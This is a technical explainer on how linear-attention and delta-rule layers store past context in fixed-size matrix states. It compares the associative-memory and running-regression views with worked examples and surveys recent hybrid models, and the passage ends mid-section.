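# Recurrent States as Associative Memories in Linear-Attention and Delta-Rule Models

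## How linear attention turns the past into one matrix

Linear attention is a family of neural-network layers that carry information from earlier text to later text in a language model. Softmax attention, the more common layer for this job, keeps a record of every token it has processed, so its memory grows with the text. A linear-attention layer instead keeps matrices of fixed size and changes them slightly at each token, so the same matrices hold whatever it retains from the first and last pages of a long document.

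Researchers often describe such a matrix as an associative memory, a store of pairs in which the first member of a pair retrieves the second. One competing description is that the matrix is the running solution of a regression problem, and another is that it is a learned summary whose parts need not correspond to any pairs. All three descriptions start from the same few lines of algebra.

### Tokens, layers and heads

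A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has a sequence mixer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position alone (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, *Zoology*, 2023). Softmax attention and linear attention are both sequence mixers.

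An attention layer multiplies the vector of token t by three trained matrices to get a key k_t, a value v_t and a query q_t. The value is the content to store, the key is the address to store it under, and the query is the address to look up. The matrices are fixed after training, but the keys, values and queries vary with the text. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own shorter keys, values and queries.

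These vectors describe the token alone only in the first layer. In later layers, the input already contains information that earlier layers gathered from elsewhere in the text, so a key in layer 20 describes the token in its context.

### Softmax attention as a weighted average

To compute its output for token t, a softmax-attention head compares the query q_t with the key of every token so far. The comparison is a dot product, k_iᵀq_t, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head raises e to the power of each score (after dividing the scores by a constant) and then divides the results by their sum. That gives one positive weight a_i per past token, and the weights add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values:

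o_t = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_t v_t

The exponential concentrates the weighted average on the tokens with the highest scores. If two past tokens have scores of 4 and 1, dividing each score by their sum would give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, while softmax gives about 0.95 and 0.05. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on a single token among thousands.

To do this at every step, the model has to keep the keys and values of all past tokens in a growing list called the KV cache. It compares each new token with all earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

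### Removing the softmax

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, derive linear attention by deleting the softmax and seeing what the remaining algebra allows. Without the exponential and the division, the raw scores serve as weights:

o_t = v_1 (k_1ᵀq_t) + v_2 (k_2ᵀq_t) + … + v_t (k_tᵀq_t)

Matrix multiplication permits moving the brackets, so v_i (k_iᵀq_t) equals (v_i k_iᵀ) q_t. On the left is a vector times a number. On the right is a matrix, v_i k_iᵀ, times the query. The same query now stands at the end of every term, and it factors out:

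o_t = (v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_t k_tᵀ) q_t

The bracket no longer contains the query. A head can therefore build it up as it goes along, without knowing what later tokens will ask for. Call the bracket the state, S_t. It differs from the state one token earlier by a single term, which gives the recurrence on which everything else rests:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

The state starts as all zeros. The first line is the write and the second is the read. If values have d_v entries and keys have d_k, the state has d_v rows and d_k columns, however long the text becomes. (Many papers use the transpose, with rows and columns swapped, and read with S_tᵀq_t. Nothing of substance hangs on it.)

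The product v kᵀ is an outer product: a column times a row, which yields every entry of the one multiplied by every entry of the other. Suppose the first token has key (1, 0) and value (3, 5), and the second has key (0, 1) and value (2, 7). The two writes and their sum are

```
first write    second write    state
 3  0            0  2           3  2
 5  0            0  7           5  7
```

Reading with the query (1, 0) returns the first column, (3, 5), which is the first value. Reading with (0, 1) returns the second value, (2, 7). A query between the two keys, such as (0.6, 0.8), returns (3.4, 8.6), which is 0.6 times the first value plus 0.8 times the second. The sum over past tokens would give the same result, since the two forms are equal. The first two reads each return a single value because the keys are at right angles. If the keys overlapped, reading with either one would also return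 some of the other's value.

Irie and Gershman infer from this equality that, without the softmax, an unlimited cache of past keys and values can do no more than one matrix of fixed size. Ordinary attention gets its power from combining the cache with the softmax's sharp retrieval.

Deleting the softmax is the crudest form of linear attention. The softmax's exponential prevents the regrouping because it combines key and query inside one function. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) presents linear attention as an approximation that uses a feature map φ, chosen so that φ(k)ᵀφ(q) is close to the exponential of the score. The regrouping then works with φ(k) and φ(q) in place of k and q. The linear transformer of Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) used a simple φ that keeps every entry positive. It also kept a running sum of the keys, z_t, and divided each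 read by z_tᵀφ(q_t) so that the weights still added up to one. Other feature maps approximate the exponential more closely, but Irie and Gershman note that they perform poorly in practice and that later models also omit the division.

Each token now takes a constant amount of computation, but according to Cerruti and colleagues, the plain recurrence cannot sharpen a read or forget. Old writes stay in the sum permanently. Most successors therefore change the write. A decay gate shrinks the old state by a factor α before each write. The delta rule reads what the state already returns for the new key, subtracts it from the new value, and writes only the difference. Gated DeltaNet combines the two, and Kimi Delta Attention gives each key channel (each column of the state) its own decay factor.

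### What surrounds the matrix

In a working model, other parts of the layer process what enters and leaves the recurrent state. *Memory by Design* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, modelled on Gated DeltaNet. Trained matrices produce the keys, values and queries, and each then passes through a short convolution of length four, which mixes a token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Next, an activation function called SiLU leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The layer then scales keys and queries to length one. After reading from the state, it rescales the output vector to a standard size. In language models, an output gate then multiplies each entry by a factor computed from the current token, and a last trained matrix, the output projection, mixes the heads back together. Kimi's (2026) diagram of its Kimi K3 model shows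 much the same sequence.

The short convolution is small, but it plays an important part in linking one token to the next. For "Tim" to bring back "Rice" later in a text that mentions Tim Rice, the layer should store the value of "Rice" under the key of "Tim". But the recurrence pairs each token's value with that same token's key. The convolution makes the link possible by mixing some of "Tim" into the key computed at "Rice". Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, point out that this local shift allows a single layer to solve recall tasks without relying on a layer below. Because of this mixing, a stored key is usually a blend of neighbouring tokens.

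Because the output is rescaled after the read, it would be practically the same if every number in the state were ten times larger. The rest of the network therefore receives mainly the direction of the read, after the output gate has turned parts of it up or down.

### Sizes, and the models that carry such states

Alibaba's Qwen team lists 32 layers for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters. They are arranged in eight groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax attention layer. Each of the 24 Gated DeltaNet layers has 32 heads, and each head's recurrent state is a 128 by 128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (Shin, 2026) puts the total at about 12.6 million numbers, whatever the length of the text. The eight attention layers add 16,384 numbers to the KV cache with every token,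 so the cache reaches the size of the recurrent state at about 768 tokens. At the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens, the cache is about 340 times larger than the state.

The 32 memories in each layer share keys and queries in pairs. The layer computes only 16 sets of them, and *Qwen3.5 4B*, an engineering note on porting the model, describes how the code repeats each set across the 32 value heads. The two matrices in each pair therefore receive writes at the same addresses but with different contents.

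A single head compresses the past heavily. Its matrix holds 16,384 numbers, enough to store 64 keys and their values in full, but the head writes to it 262,144 times over a text of the maximum length.

Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model: it mixes layers that carry a recurrent state with some layers of softmax attention. The state-carrying layers may be linear attention or state-space layers, a related design that comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. In Mamba-2, the best-known recent example, the state is also a matrix, with a decay gate and a plain additive write. Kimi Linear is a hybrid too, with Kimi Delta Attention in three layers out of four. RWKV-7 carries a matrix state in each head and has no softmax attention at all. Some of the larger open models of 2026 are hybrids of this kind as well, and the table sets three of them beside Qwen3.5-4B:

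| Model | Layers with a matrix state | Layers that retrieve from past tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 softmax attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 sparse attention |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 attention with a compressed cache |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 sparse attention |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, differs from K3 only in the right-hand column. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that its 24 remaining attention layers select up to 2,048 past positions per query, whereas K3's attended to the whole text.

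Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, classify 17 of 27 model releases from 2026 as hybrids, compared with none of six from 2022 and 2023. Their definition is wider than the one above because it includes models that mix local and global attention. Of the eleven leading open-weight models they examined, only five have layers with a recurrent state, while all eleven keep some layers that retrieve from individual past tokens. When a hybrid recalls a name from 50,000 tokens back, its attention layers may have retrieved it, so the recall alone is weak evidence about what the matrices hold.

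### A test for recall

The standard test for recall is multi-query associative recall (MQAR), introduced by Arora and colleagues. They had trained 17 language models and found that designs built from convolutions and gates trailed attention. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that complete a rare word pair already seen in the same text, although these made up only 6.4% of tokens. Yet the same designs had solved earlier synthetic recall tests perfectly. Those tests required recalling only one item per sequence, at a fixed position, from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances.

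An MQAR sequence lists key-value pairs and then asks for the values of several keys. Arora and colleagues give this example:

```
A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2  →  A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?
```

The correct answers are 4, 6, 1, 2, 3. In general, whenever a token has occurred before, the model must output the token that followed it. Lindqvist and Orvieto's version has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. The key-value pairs come first, followed by the queries, which are scattered among filler tokens. Each sequence uses a new random pairing of keys and values, so the trained weights cannot contain the answers. In a model without softmax attention, an answer can reach a distant query only through the recurrent states.

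A high score on MQAR therefore proves that the states carry the information, but not in what form. Anyone with access to a KV cache can go through its entries one at a time, because it stores them as a list, whereas a state is a sum, and different lists can have the same sum. The matrix in the example above, with rows (3, 2) and (5, 7), also results from storing (2, 7) under the key (1, 1) and (1, −2) under the key (1, 0). Can the model look up single entries in such a matrix, and can a researcher who has the matrix do the same?

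## The view that the state stores key-value pairs

In the associative-memory view, each token stores its value in the state under its key, and a later query that resembles the key retrieves that value, mixed with some of the state's other contents. Engineers and neuroscientists described matrices that work this way almost fifty years before the first linear transformer, and the view's best-known defenders regard linear attention as a new use of the same device.

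### From correlation matrices to linear attention

*Correlation Matrix Memories* (Kohonen, 1972) describes a memory that stores pairs of key and data vectors by adding the outer product of each pair to a single matrix. A linear-attention head accumulates the same sum, up to a constant factor.

Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, arrived at nearly the same matrix by modeling the nervous system. In the model, one group of neurons projects to another, and the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities. If the sending neurons show the pattern k and the receiving neurons the pattern v, the connection from sender 3 to receiver 5 changes by the third entry of k times the fifth entry of v. Together, these changes form the matrix v kᵀ. Each pair is spread across all the connections, which also store the other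 pairs.

People supplied the patterns in these early systems. The rules for associating them were also fixed in advance, as Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) recount in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "fast weight" networks of 1991 and 1992 learned what to associate. Each system has a slow network and a fast network. For each input x, the slow network uses its trained weights to compute two vectors and adds their outer product to the fast network's weight matrix. The fast network then multiplies x by that matrix to produce the output. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, adjusts only the slow network, which learns what to write to the matrix. Others had proposed rapidly changing weights in the 1980s, but according to Irie and Gershman, those proposals had no way to learn how the weights should change. They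 also note that the outer product makes the updates practical because the slow network has far fewer numbers to produce. To change a 128 by 128 matrix, it produces only two vectors of 128 numbers instead of all 16,384 entries.

In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues connected such a matrix to attention. Their recurrent network stores its own hidden vector h in the matrix at each step, so h serves as both key and value. Before each write, the network multiplies the matrix by λ (0.95 in most of their experiments). Multiplying the current hidden vector by this matrix gives a weighted sum of all past hidden vectors, where each weight is the dot product of the past vector with the current one, multiplied by λ once for each step since. They tested recall with strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", where the correct answer is 9. With 20 recurrent units, the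 fast-weight network got 1.81% of answers wrong, while an LSTM, a standard recurrent network whose memory is a vector, got 60.81% wrong. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so the matrix helped when the vector was too small to hold the pairs.

In linear attention, the slow weights are the trained matrices that produce keys, values and queries, and the fast weights are the state. Schlag and colleagues showed that removing the softmax from attention leaves the 1991 update rule, except that the network reads with a separate query instead of the raw input and applies no activation function to the state matrix.

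The best argument for treating the state as a memory may be that it led Schlag and colleagues to replace the additive rule with the delta rule. They reasoned that a memory of finite size must eventually overfill, and that a rule that only adds cannot correct an entry. Viewing linear attention as a low-compute approximation of softmax attention would not have suggested this change. In a 40-million-parameter model tested on Wikipedia articles, the delta rule lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1 for softmax attention.

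### What a read returns

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, split a read into a signal and a noise term. Suppose that the query equals one of the stored keys, k_j. Multiplying it by the state gives

S k_j = v_j (k_jᵀk_j) + the sum over all other tokens i of v_i (k_iᵀk_j)

The first term is the wanted value scaled by k_jᵀk_j, which is 1 if keys have length one. The remaining terms are interference from the other stored values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. The interference is zero for every choice of values only when all the other keys are orthogonal to k_j.

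In an example with two tokens, the first stores the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0), and the second stores the value (0, 1) under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one.

```
first write    second write    state
 1  0           0    0          1    0
 0  0           0.6  0.8        0.6  0.8
```

Reading with the first key returns the first column, (1, 0.6). The 1 is the wanted value, and the 0.6 is interference from the second value, scaled by the two keys' dot product of 0.6. Reading with the second key returns (0.6, 1), where the 0.6 is interference from the first value.

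Whether this counts as an error depends on how the model uses the result. The vector (1, 0.6) is far from (1, 0), but if the model only has to choose between the two stored values, it can compare the read with each of them, and the right one scores 1 against 0.6. This looser standard, called top-1 retrieval, tolerates only limited interference. If a third token writes (0, 1) again, under the key (0.8, 0.6), reading with the first key adds another 0.8 to the second entry and returns (1, 1.4), so the model chooses the wrong value.

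Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) showed that even when keys overlap, some matrix returns every stored item exactly as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. For the two pairs above, that matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (−0.75, 1.25). The additive rule does not produce this matrix because it writes the second pair without accounting for what the state already returns for the second key.

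The expansion of the read is an identity, so it holds for any vectors, including those in an untrained model with random weights. It therefore doesn't show whether the pairs mean anything. Zhong and colleagues also describe the feed-forward layers of a transformer as associative memories, with one weight matrix supplying the keys and the other the values. Because the description fits so many parts of a network, applying it to any one of them is not very informative until someone specifies what would count against it.

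### How decay changes the store

Designs with decay gates differ mainly in how many decay factors they use and whether those factors depend on the text. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write many of these designs as one formula in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*. In the table, Diag(α) is the diagonal matrix with the numbers α on its diagonal. Multiplying the state by it from the right scales each key channel by its own factor.

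| Design | Update | Decay factors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | none |
| RetNet | S_t = γ S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | one per head, fixed after training |
| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ | one per head, computed from the token |
| RWKV-5 | S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(w) + v_t k_tᵀ | one per key channel, fixed after training |
| Gated linear attention, RWKV-6 | S_t = S_{t−1} Diag(α_t) + v_t k_tᵀ | one per key channel, computed from the token |

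With one factor per head, the weight of token i in a read at token t is the old overlap times every decay factor since the write:

weight of v_i = (α_{i+1} × α_{i+2} × … × α_t) (k_iᵀq_t)

With a fixed decay factor of 0.99, a write keeps about 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. If the decay factor α depends on the token, the head can preserve the stored pairs through a passage by keeping α near 1, or nearly erase them with a single small α.

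Decay reduces interference from old writes but makes them more vulnerable to interference from new ones. If the state in the two-key example is halved before the second write, its rows become (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Reading with the second key then returns (0.3, 1), which has less interference than without decay. But reading with the first key returns (0.5, 0.6), so the wrong value now scores higher. A single decay factor per head cannot avoid this trade-off because it weakens everything in the matrix equally, leaving the relative strengths of old associations unchanged.

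With one factor per key channel, the weight becomes a sum over channels c:

weight of v_i = sum over c of k_{i,c} q_{t,c} (α_{i+1,c} × … × α_{t,c})

A head can now clear some columns and leave others alone. If it has learned to use different channels for different kinds of key, it can forget one kind and keep another. But the decay also changes the stored key. Suppose a token wrote its value under the key (0.6, 0.8) and the first channel has since decayed by half. The state is the same as if the token had written that value under the key (0.3, 0.8). The value is intact, but its key matches a slightly different query.

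A separate gate for every entry of the matrix would be even more flexible, but computing it directly would require an enormous number of trained weights. Yang and colleagues tried a version with fewer weights that gates both the key and value sides, but it was only marginally better than gating the key channels alone. They also bias their gates towards retaining content by taking the sixteenth root of a number between 0 and 1. If that number is 0.5 at every token, the channel takes 16 tokens to lose half its content.

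In tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, gated linear attention scored 19.9, 50.6 and 42.6 on three tasks that require finding information in a given text, while RetNet scored 14.3, 42.8 and 34.7. A softmax transformer scored well above both on the first two tasks, at 27.4 and 66.6, but below both on the third. The gain over RetNet fits the memory view, since a memory that forgets selectively should keep more of the information that later queries look up. The gain would also fit any other account in which the state has limited capacity, so it doesn't favor the memory view over those accounts.

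*RWKV* (Peng, Alcaide and colleagues, 2023) introduced RWKV-4, whose decaying state is only a vector, and the model cannot use a query to look up a value by its key. Each output channel is a weighted average of that channel in past values, with weights that depend on each past token's key and age but not on a query. The current token produces a vector called the receptance, which scales each channel of the finished average but cannot change the relative weights of past tokens.

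*Eagle and Finch* (Peng, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) presented RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, which replace the vectors with a matrix for each head. Both models write outer products of values and keys to this matrix, and the receptance now multiplies it as a query would. During the read, the current token's write is weighted by a separate trained boost for each key channel, while earlier tokens come from the decaying state. When Yang and colleagues compared several designs on MQAR, the three with matrix states (RetNet, Mamba and gated linear attention) all outperformed RWKV-4 and Hyena, a convolutional design. These models differ in other ways too, but one would expect this result if recall requires matching queries to keys inside the state.

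### Four predictions

The algebra holds for any vectors, so an experiment can refute only claims about the keys, queries and values that trained models produce. The memory view includes at least four such claims.

Interference should grow with the overlap between keys and with the number of stored pairs. For random keys and values, Zhong and colleagues calculate that the squared size of the interference, relative to that of the wanted value, is roughly the number of pairs divided by d_k. Trained keys are not random, so the exact curve may differ, but interference should still grow with the number of pairs. In *Direct access attention* (2026), Dennis, Patil and colleagues varied the number of stored pairs in one-layer models with equal parameter counts. At 512 pairs, softmax attention still recalled everything, while linear attention's accuracy had dropped to 34%. The experiment did not control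 the overlap between keys, which depended on training. A sharper test would hold the number of pairs constant and make the keys more alike. The prediction would fail if errors did not increase or depended only on the length of the text.

The view also implies that an additive store cannot replace a value. If two tokens write different values under the same key, a read returns their sum. Addition ignores order, so the current value cannot be identified from the state. This follows from the algebra when the keys are identical, but a trained model might avoid the problem. Later layers compute keys from context, so the second write could go to a slightly different address. A lower layer could retrieve the old value and pass up only the difference between it and the new one, or a decay gate could shrink the old value along with everything else that shares the gate. The view therefore predicts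 that a single additive layer without decay will not reliably return the latest value when a text reassigns a key.

Retrieval should work when the query is similar to the stored key, even without an exact match, and should get worse as the two become less similar. With the query (0.8, 0.6), the two-key store without decay returns (0.8, 0.96), which gives more weight to the second value because the query is closer to the second key. In a real model, separate trained matrices produce queries and keys, so only training can align them. One can test for this alignment by recording both at tokens where the model recalls something correctly through its state. The query should overlap more with the key of the right token than with the keys of other tokens, after allowing for decay. If correct recall were just as common without that overlap, the state would have to be supplying the answer in some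 other way.

Finally, if the state stores key-value pairs, multiplying it by a key should return the matching value. A researcher can test this by recording a token's key and value at the write, running the model on more tokens, and multiplying the later state by the recorded key. The result should be closer to the recorded value than to other tokens' values, at least while the load is modest and the decay gates have not erased the write. If the model has a gate on each key channel, the researcher should also record the decay factors, because they change the address after the write. If the result is no closer to the right value than to the others under these favourable conditions, the state does not work as a store of separate pairs, even though it is a sum of outer products.

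## The view that the state is a running regression fit

Fitting a regression means adjusting the numbers in a formula until its outputs are close to known answers. In the regression view, the state is a matrix that acts as a small linear model, taking a key and returning a value. Each token supplies one training example, with its key as the input and its value as the answer, and the layer adjusts the matrix towards that example before processing the next token.

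In both this view and the pair-store view, multiplying the state by a key should give roughly the value that went with it, but the two views differ on what the matrix contains. In this view, the pairs are the data and the matrix holds the parameters fitted to them. Similarly, a straight line fitted to a hundred points may pass close to most of them, but its slope and intercept are not a list of those points, and the line also gives an answer for inputs that were not in the data.

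### One gradient step per token

Take a token with key k and value v. The state S currently returns S k for that key, so its error is S k − v. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, measure the error with half its squared length:

L(S) = ½ ‖S k − v‖²

The gradient of this loss gives the rate at which L changes with each entry of S. The entry in row r and column c affects only the r-th output, in proportion to the c-th entry of the key. Its derivative is therefore the r-th entry of the error times the c-th entry of the key. Together, these derivatives form an outer product:

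gradient = (S k − v) kᵀ

A gradient step moves the matrix in the opposite direction, by an amount that depends on a step size β:

S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t − v_t) k_tᵀ

Multiplying out gives the usual form of the delta rule, where I is the identity matrix:

S_t = S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The write strength, which Schlag and colleagues introduced to blend an old value with a new one, is also the learning rate of a regression. Widrow and Hoff published the delta rule in 1960, and signal-processing engineers call it the least-mean-squares algorithm.

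Multiplying the new state by k_t shows that the step multiplies the error by 1 − β‖k‖². For a key of length one, the new read is (1 − β) times the old read plus β times the new value, so β = 1 gives an exact fit and β = 0 changes nothing. For a key of length two, β = 1 would reverse the error's sign and triple its size, which is one reason to scale keys to length one. Wang, Shi and Fox (2025) note in *Test-time regression* that a step of 1/‖k‖² fits the current pair exactly whatever the key's length. Mathematicians have used this version, called Kaczmarz's method, since 1937 to solve systems of linear equations.

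The additive rule is also a gradient step, but on a cruder loss, −vᵀS k, which is lower when the read points the same way as the value. The gradient of this loss is −v kᵀ, which doesn't contain S, so the head writes the same thing whether the state was already right or badly wrong. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuitive explanation for the weaker recall of plain linear attention.

### Fitting one pair disturbs another

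The two-key example shows the price of fitting pairs one at a time. The first token stores the value (1, 0) under the key (1, 0), and the second stores (0, 1) under (0.6, 0.8). With an empty state and β = 1, the first write is the same as under the additive rule, because there is nothing to correct yet. By the time the second token arrives, the state already returns (0.6, 0) for its key. The head therefore writes (0, 1) − (0.6, 0) = (−0.6, 1) under the second key:

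```
state before    correction       state after
 1  0           −0.36  −0.48     0.64  −0.48
 0  0            0.6    0.8      0.6    0.8
```

With the delta rule, reading with the second key now returns exactly (0, 1), but the older pair is recalled less accurately than under the additive rule. Reading with the first key returns (0.64, 0.6), where the additive rule gave (1, 0.6). The interference from the second value is unchanged, and the component for the correct value has shrunk by about a third. A model that chooses the higher-scoring value still chooses correctly, but its margin has dropped from 0.4 to 0.04.

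The order of the tokens now matters. If the second pair comes first, the final state returns (1, 0) for the first key and (0.6, 0.64) for the second. Under the additive rule, both orders give the same matrix.

Repetition also works differently. Suppose the text presents the same two pairs again, with identical keys and values:

| Rule | Read with first key | Read with second key |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, one pass | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
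| Additive, two passes | (2, 1.2) | (1.2, 2) |
| Delta, one pass | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta, two passes | (0.87, 0.22) | (0, 1) |
| Delta, three passes | (0.95, 0.08) | (0, 1) |
| Exact fit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Under the additive rule, a second pass doubles both the signal and the interference, so their ratio stays the same. Under the delta rule, each pass multiplies the remaining error at the first key by 0.36, the square of the two keys' overlap. With repeated passes, the state approaches the matrix that Kohonen and Ruohonen described, which returns both values exactly. But a language model usually processes a pair only once, so it gets the result of the first pass.

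### Two values under one key

The advantage of the delta rule is clearest when a text changes a value. Suppose a head has stored (3, 5) in full under a key of length one, and a later token writes (2, 7) under the same key. Reading with that key then returns the sum, (5, 12), under the additive rule. Under the delta rule, it returns (2, 7) with β = 1 and the average, (2.5, 6), with β = 0.5. Experiments are needed to show whether trained models replace values this way.

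Some versions of the rule allow β up to 2. In the same example, β = 2 returns (1, 9), which overshoots the new value by as much as the old value fell short of it. Geometrically, β = 0 leaves the old state unchanged, β = 1 removes its component along the key, and β = 2 reflects the state (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025, *DeltaProduct*). As a regression step, β = 2 is useless because the error stays the same size. Designers allow it because repeated reflections let a layer track properties such as whether a count is odd or even, which fits the third view of the state better.

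### What the matrix is a sum of

Each delta-rule write adds one outer product, so the state is still a sum of outer products:

S_t = u_1 k_1ᵀ + u_2 k_2ᵀ + … + u_t k_tᵀ

u_i = β_i (v_i − S_{i−1} k_i)

The vector stored under each key is u_i, the write strength times the residual. The residual is the token's value minus what the state returned for that key at the time of writing. In the two-key example, u_1 is (1, 0) and u_2 is (−0.6, 1). Splitting the final matrix perfectly into its two writes would therefore give (−0.6, 1) under the second key, although the second token's value was (0, 1).

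Reading with the second key still returns (0, 1), because the first write contributes (0.6, 0), which cancels the −0.6. A read returns an approximation of the value, built from every write whose key overlaps with the query, while a decomposition returns the corrections. A write's value can be recovered by adding its correction to what the state returned for the same key just before the write. If a token repeats a pair that the state already fits, its correction is zero, so no decomposition can show that the token was there.

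Deleting a write is not straightforward either. Subtracting the first write from the example's final state leaves a matrix that returns (−0.6, 1) for the second key. If the first token had never occurred, the state would return (0, 1). The second correction was computed from a state that included the first write, so it is wrong once that write is removed.

A different way of expanding the same recurrence keeps the original values and changes the keys:

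S_t = sum over i of β_i v_i k_iᵀ (I − β_{i+1} k_{i+1} k_{i+1}ᵀ) … (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

Each later token removes part of any earlier key that overlaps with its own. In the example, the first value (1, 0) is now stored under (0.64, −0.48), which is at right angles to the second key, and the second value (0, 1) is stored under its original key. Both expansions describe the same matrix. The expansion with the original keys stores residuals that don't change after the write if there is no decay, while the expansion with the original values has effective keys that keep changing until the last token. Recovering what a token wrote requires choosing one expansion and recording its quantities.

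The residual form also made the delta rule practical. Substituting the sum into the definition of u_t gives

u_t = β_t (v_t − sum over earlier i of u_i (k_iᵀk_t))

This formula uses only vectors, so a program can compute the corrections without building the full matrix at every token. Yang and colleagues used it to process text in chunks, computing many positions in parallel, whereas earlier implementations processed one token at a time. This let them train a 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet on 100 billion tokens, which predicted text better than the Mamba and gated linear attention models they compared it with.

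### What each member of the family changes

Later designs still remove old content before adding new content, but they change how a head does it. In the table, S̄ is the state after decay, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last column shows the change the head adds to S̄, omitting the subscript t for the current token.

| Design | State after decay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | S̄ = S_{t−1} | β (v − S̄ k) kᵀ |
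| Gated DeltaNet | S̄ = α S_{t−1} | β (v − S̄ k) kᵀ |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S̄ = S_{t−1} Diag(α) | β (v − S̄ k) kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | S̄ = S_{t−1} Diag(α) | (w ⊙ v − S̄ (b ⊙ k)) kᵀ |
| RWKV-7 | S̄ = S_{t−1} Diag(α) | v kᵀ − (S_{t−1} κ)(a ⊙ κ)ᵀ |
| DeltaProduct | S̄ = S_{t−1} | β_j (v_j − S̄ k_j) k_jᵀ for several j in turn |

DeltaNet cannot clear its state in bulk. A write changes what the state returns only for queries that overlap with the current key, so content stored under a key that never recurs can remain for the rest of the text. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) adds a decay gate for this reason. The gate can erase most of the state when the subject changes, and the delta rule edits single associations.

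*SWGDN* (2026) points out that Gated DeltaNet computes the residual against the decayed state. The correction therefore makes up for the decay at the current key, so with β = 1 the newest pair still fits exactly. In the two-key example, halving the state before the second write leaves the second read at (0, 1) but reduces the first to (0.32, 0.6). The first read then favours the wrong value, as it did under the additive rule.

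Kimi Delta Attention replaces the single decay factor with one per key channel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, argue that this makes better use of a limited memory. They built it into a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The model outperformed a full-attention model trained with the same recipe.

In all three of these designs, β controls both how much of the old read the head removes and how much of the new value it adds. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) splits β into an erase gate b, with one number per key channel, and a write gate w, with one per value channel. With b near 0 and w near 1, the head adds a value without removing anything, as under the additive rule. With b near 1 and w near 0, it erases without adding a replacement. If every entry of both gates equals the same β, the update reduces to Kimi Delta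 Attention. In tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, Gated DeltaNet-2 had better overall results than Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and versions of Mamba-3, with its clearest gains in retrieval from long contexts. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) observes that the erase address still comes from the current token's key, and proposes a second direction along which to erase.

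RWKV-7 separates the address that a head clears, κ in the table, from the address it writes to. The layer computes both from one vector (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*). To get κ, it multiplies each channel of that vector by a trained factor and scales the result to length one. These factors range from about −5.3 to 9.4 in practice, so the two addresses can differ considerably. The vector a sets how much the head removes from each column.

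This freedom weakens the regression view. *SANE* (2026) accurately describes the RWKV-7 update as a generalisation of the delta rule, but only the original rule is a gradient step on ½‖S k − v‖². If a head reads and removes content at one address and writes its new value at another, it isn't correcting an error at either address.

DeltaProduct applies the plain delta rule several times per token. Separate trained matrices produce a new key, value and write strength β for each step, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Siems and colleagues prove that repeating the step with the same key gains nothing, because the result equals a single step with a different β. The extra power comes from using several keys, so the steps are better described as training on several examples per token than as training more on one.

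These designs are in current use. *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes optimised NVIDIA code for Gated DeltaNet, its DeltaProduct version, Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2, alongside Mamba-2.

### Test-time regression and test-time training

Wang and colleagues generalise the idea into a recipe with three choices: how much weight each past pair gets, what kind of function maps keys to values, and which algorithm fits it. With equal weights and a linear function, the best fit has a closed formula once the keys cover all d_k directions:

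S = (sum of v_i k_iᵀ) (sum of k_i k_iᵀ)⁻¹

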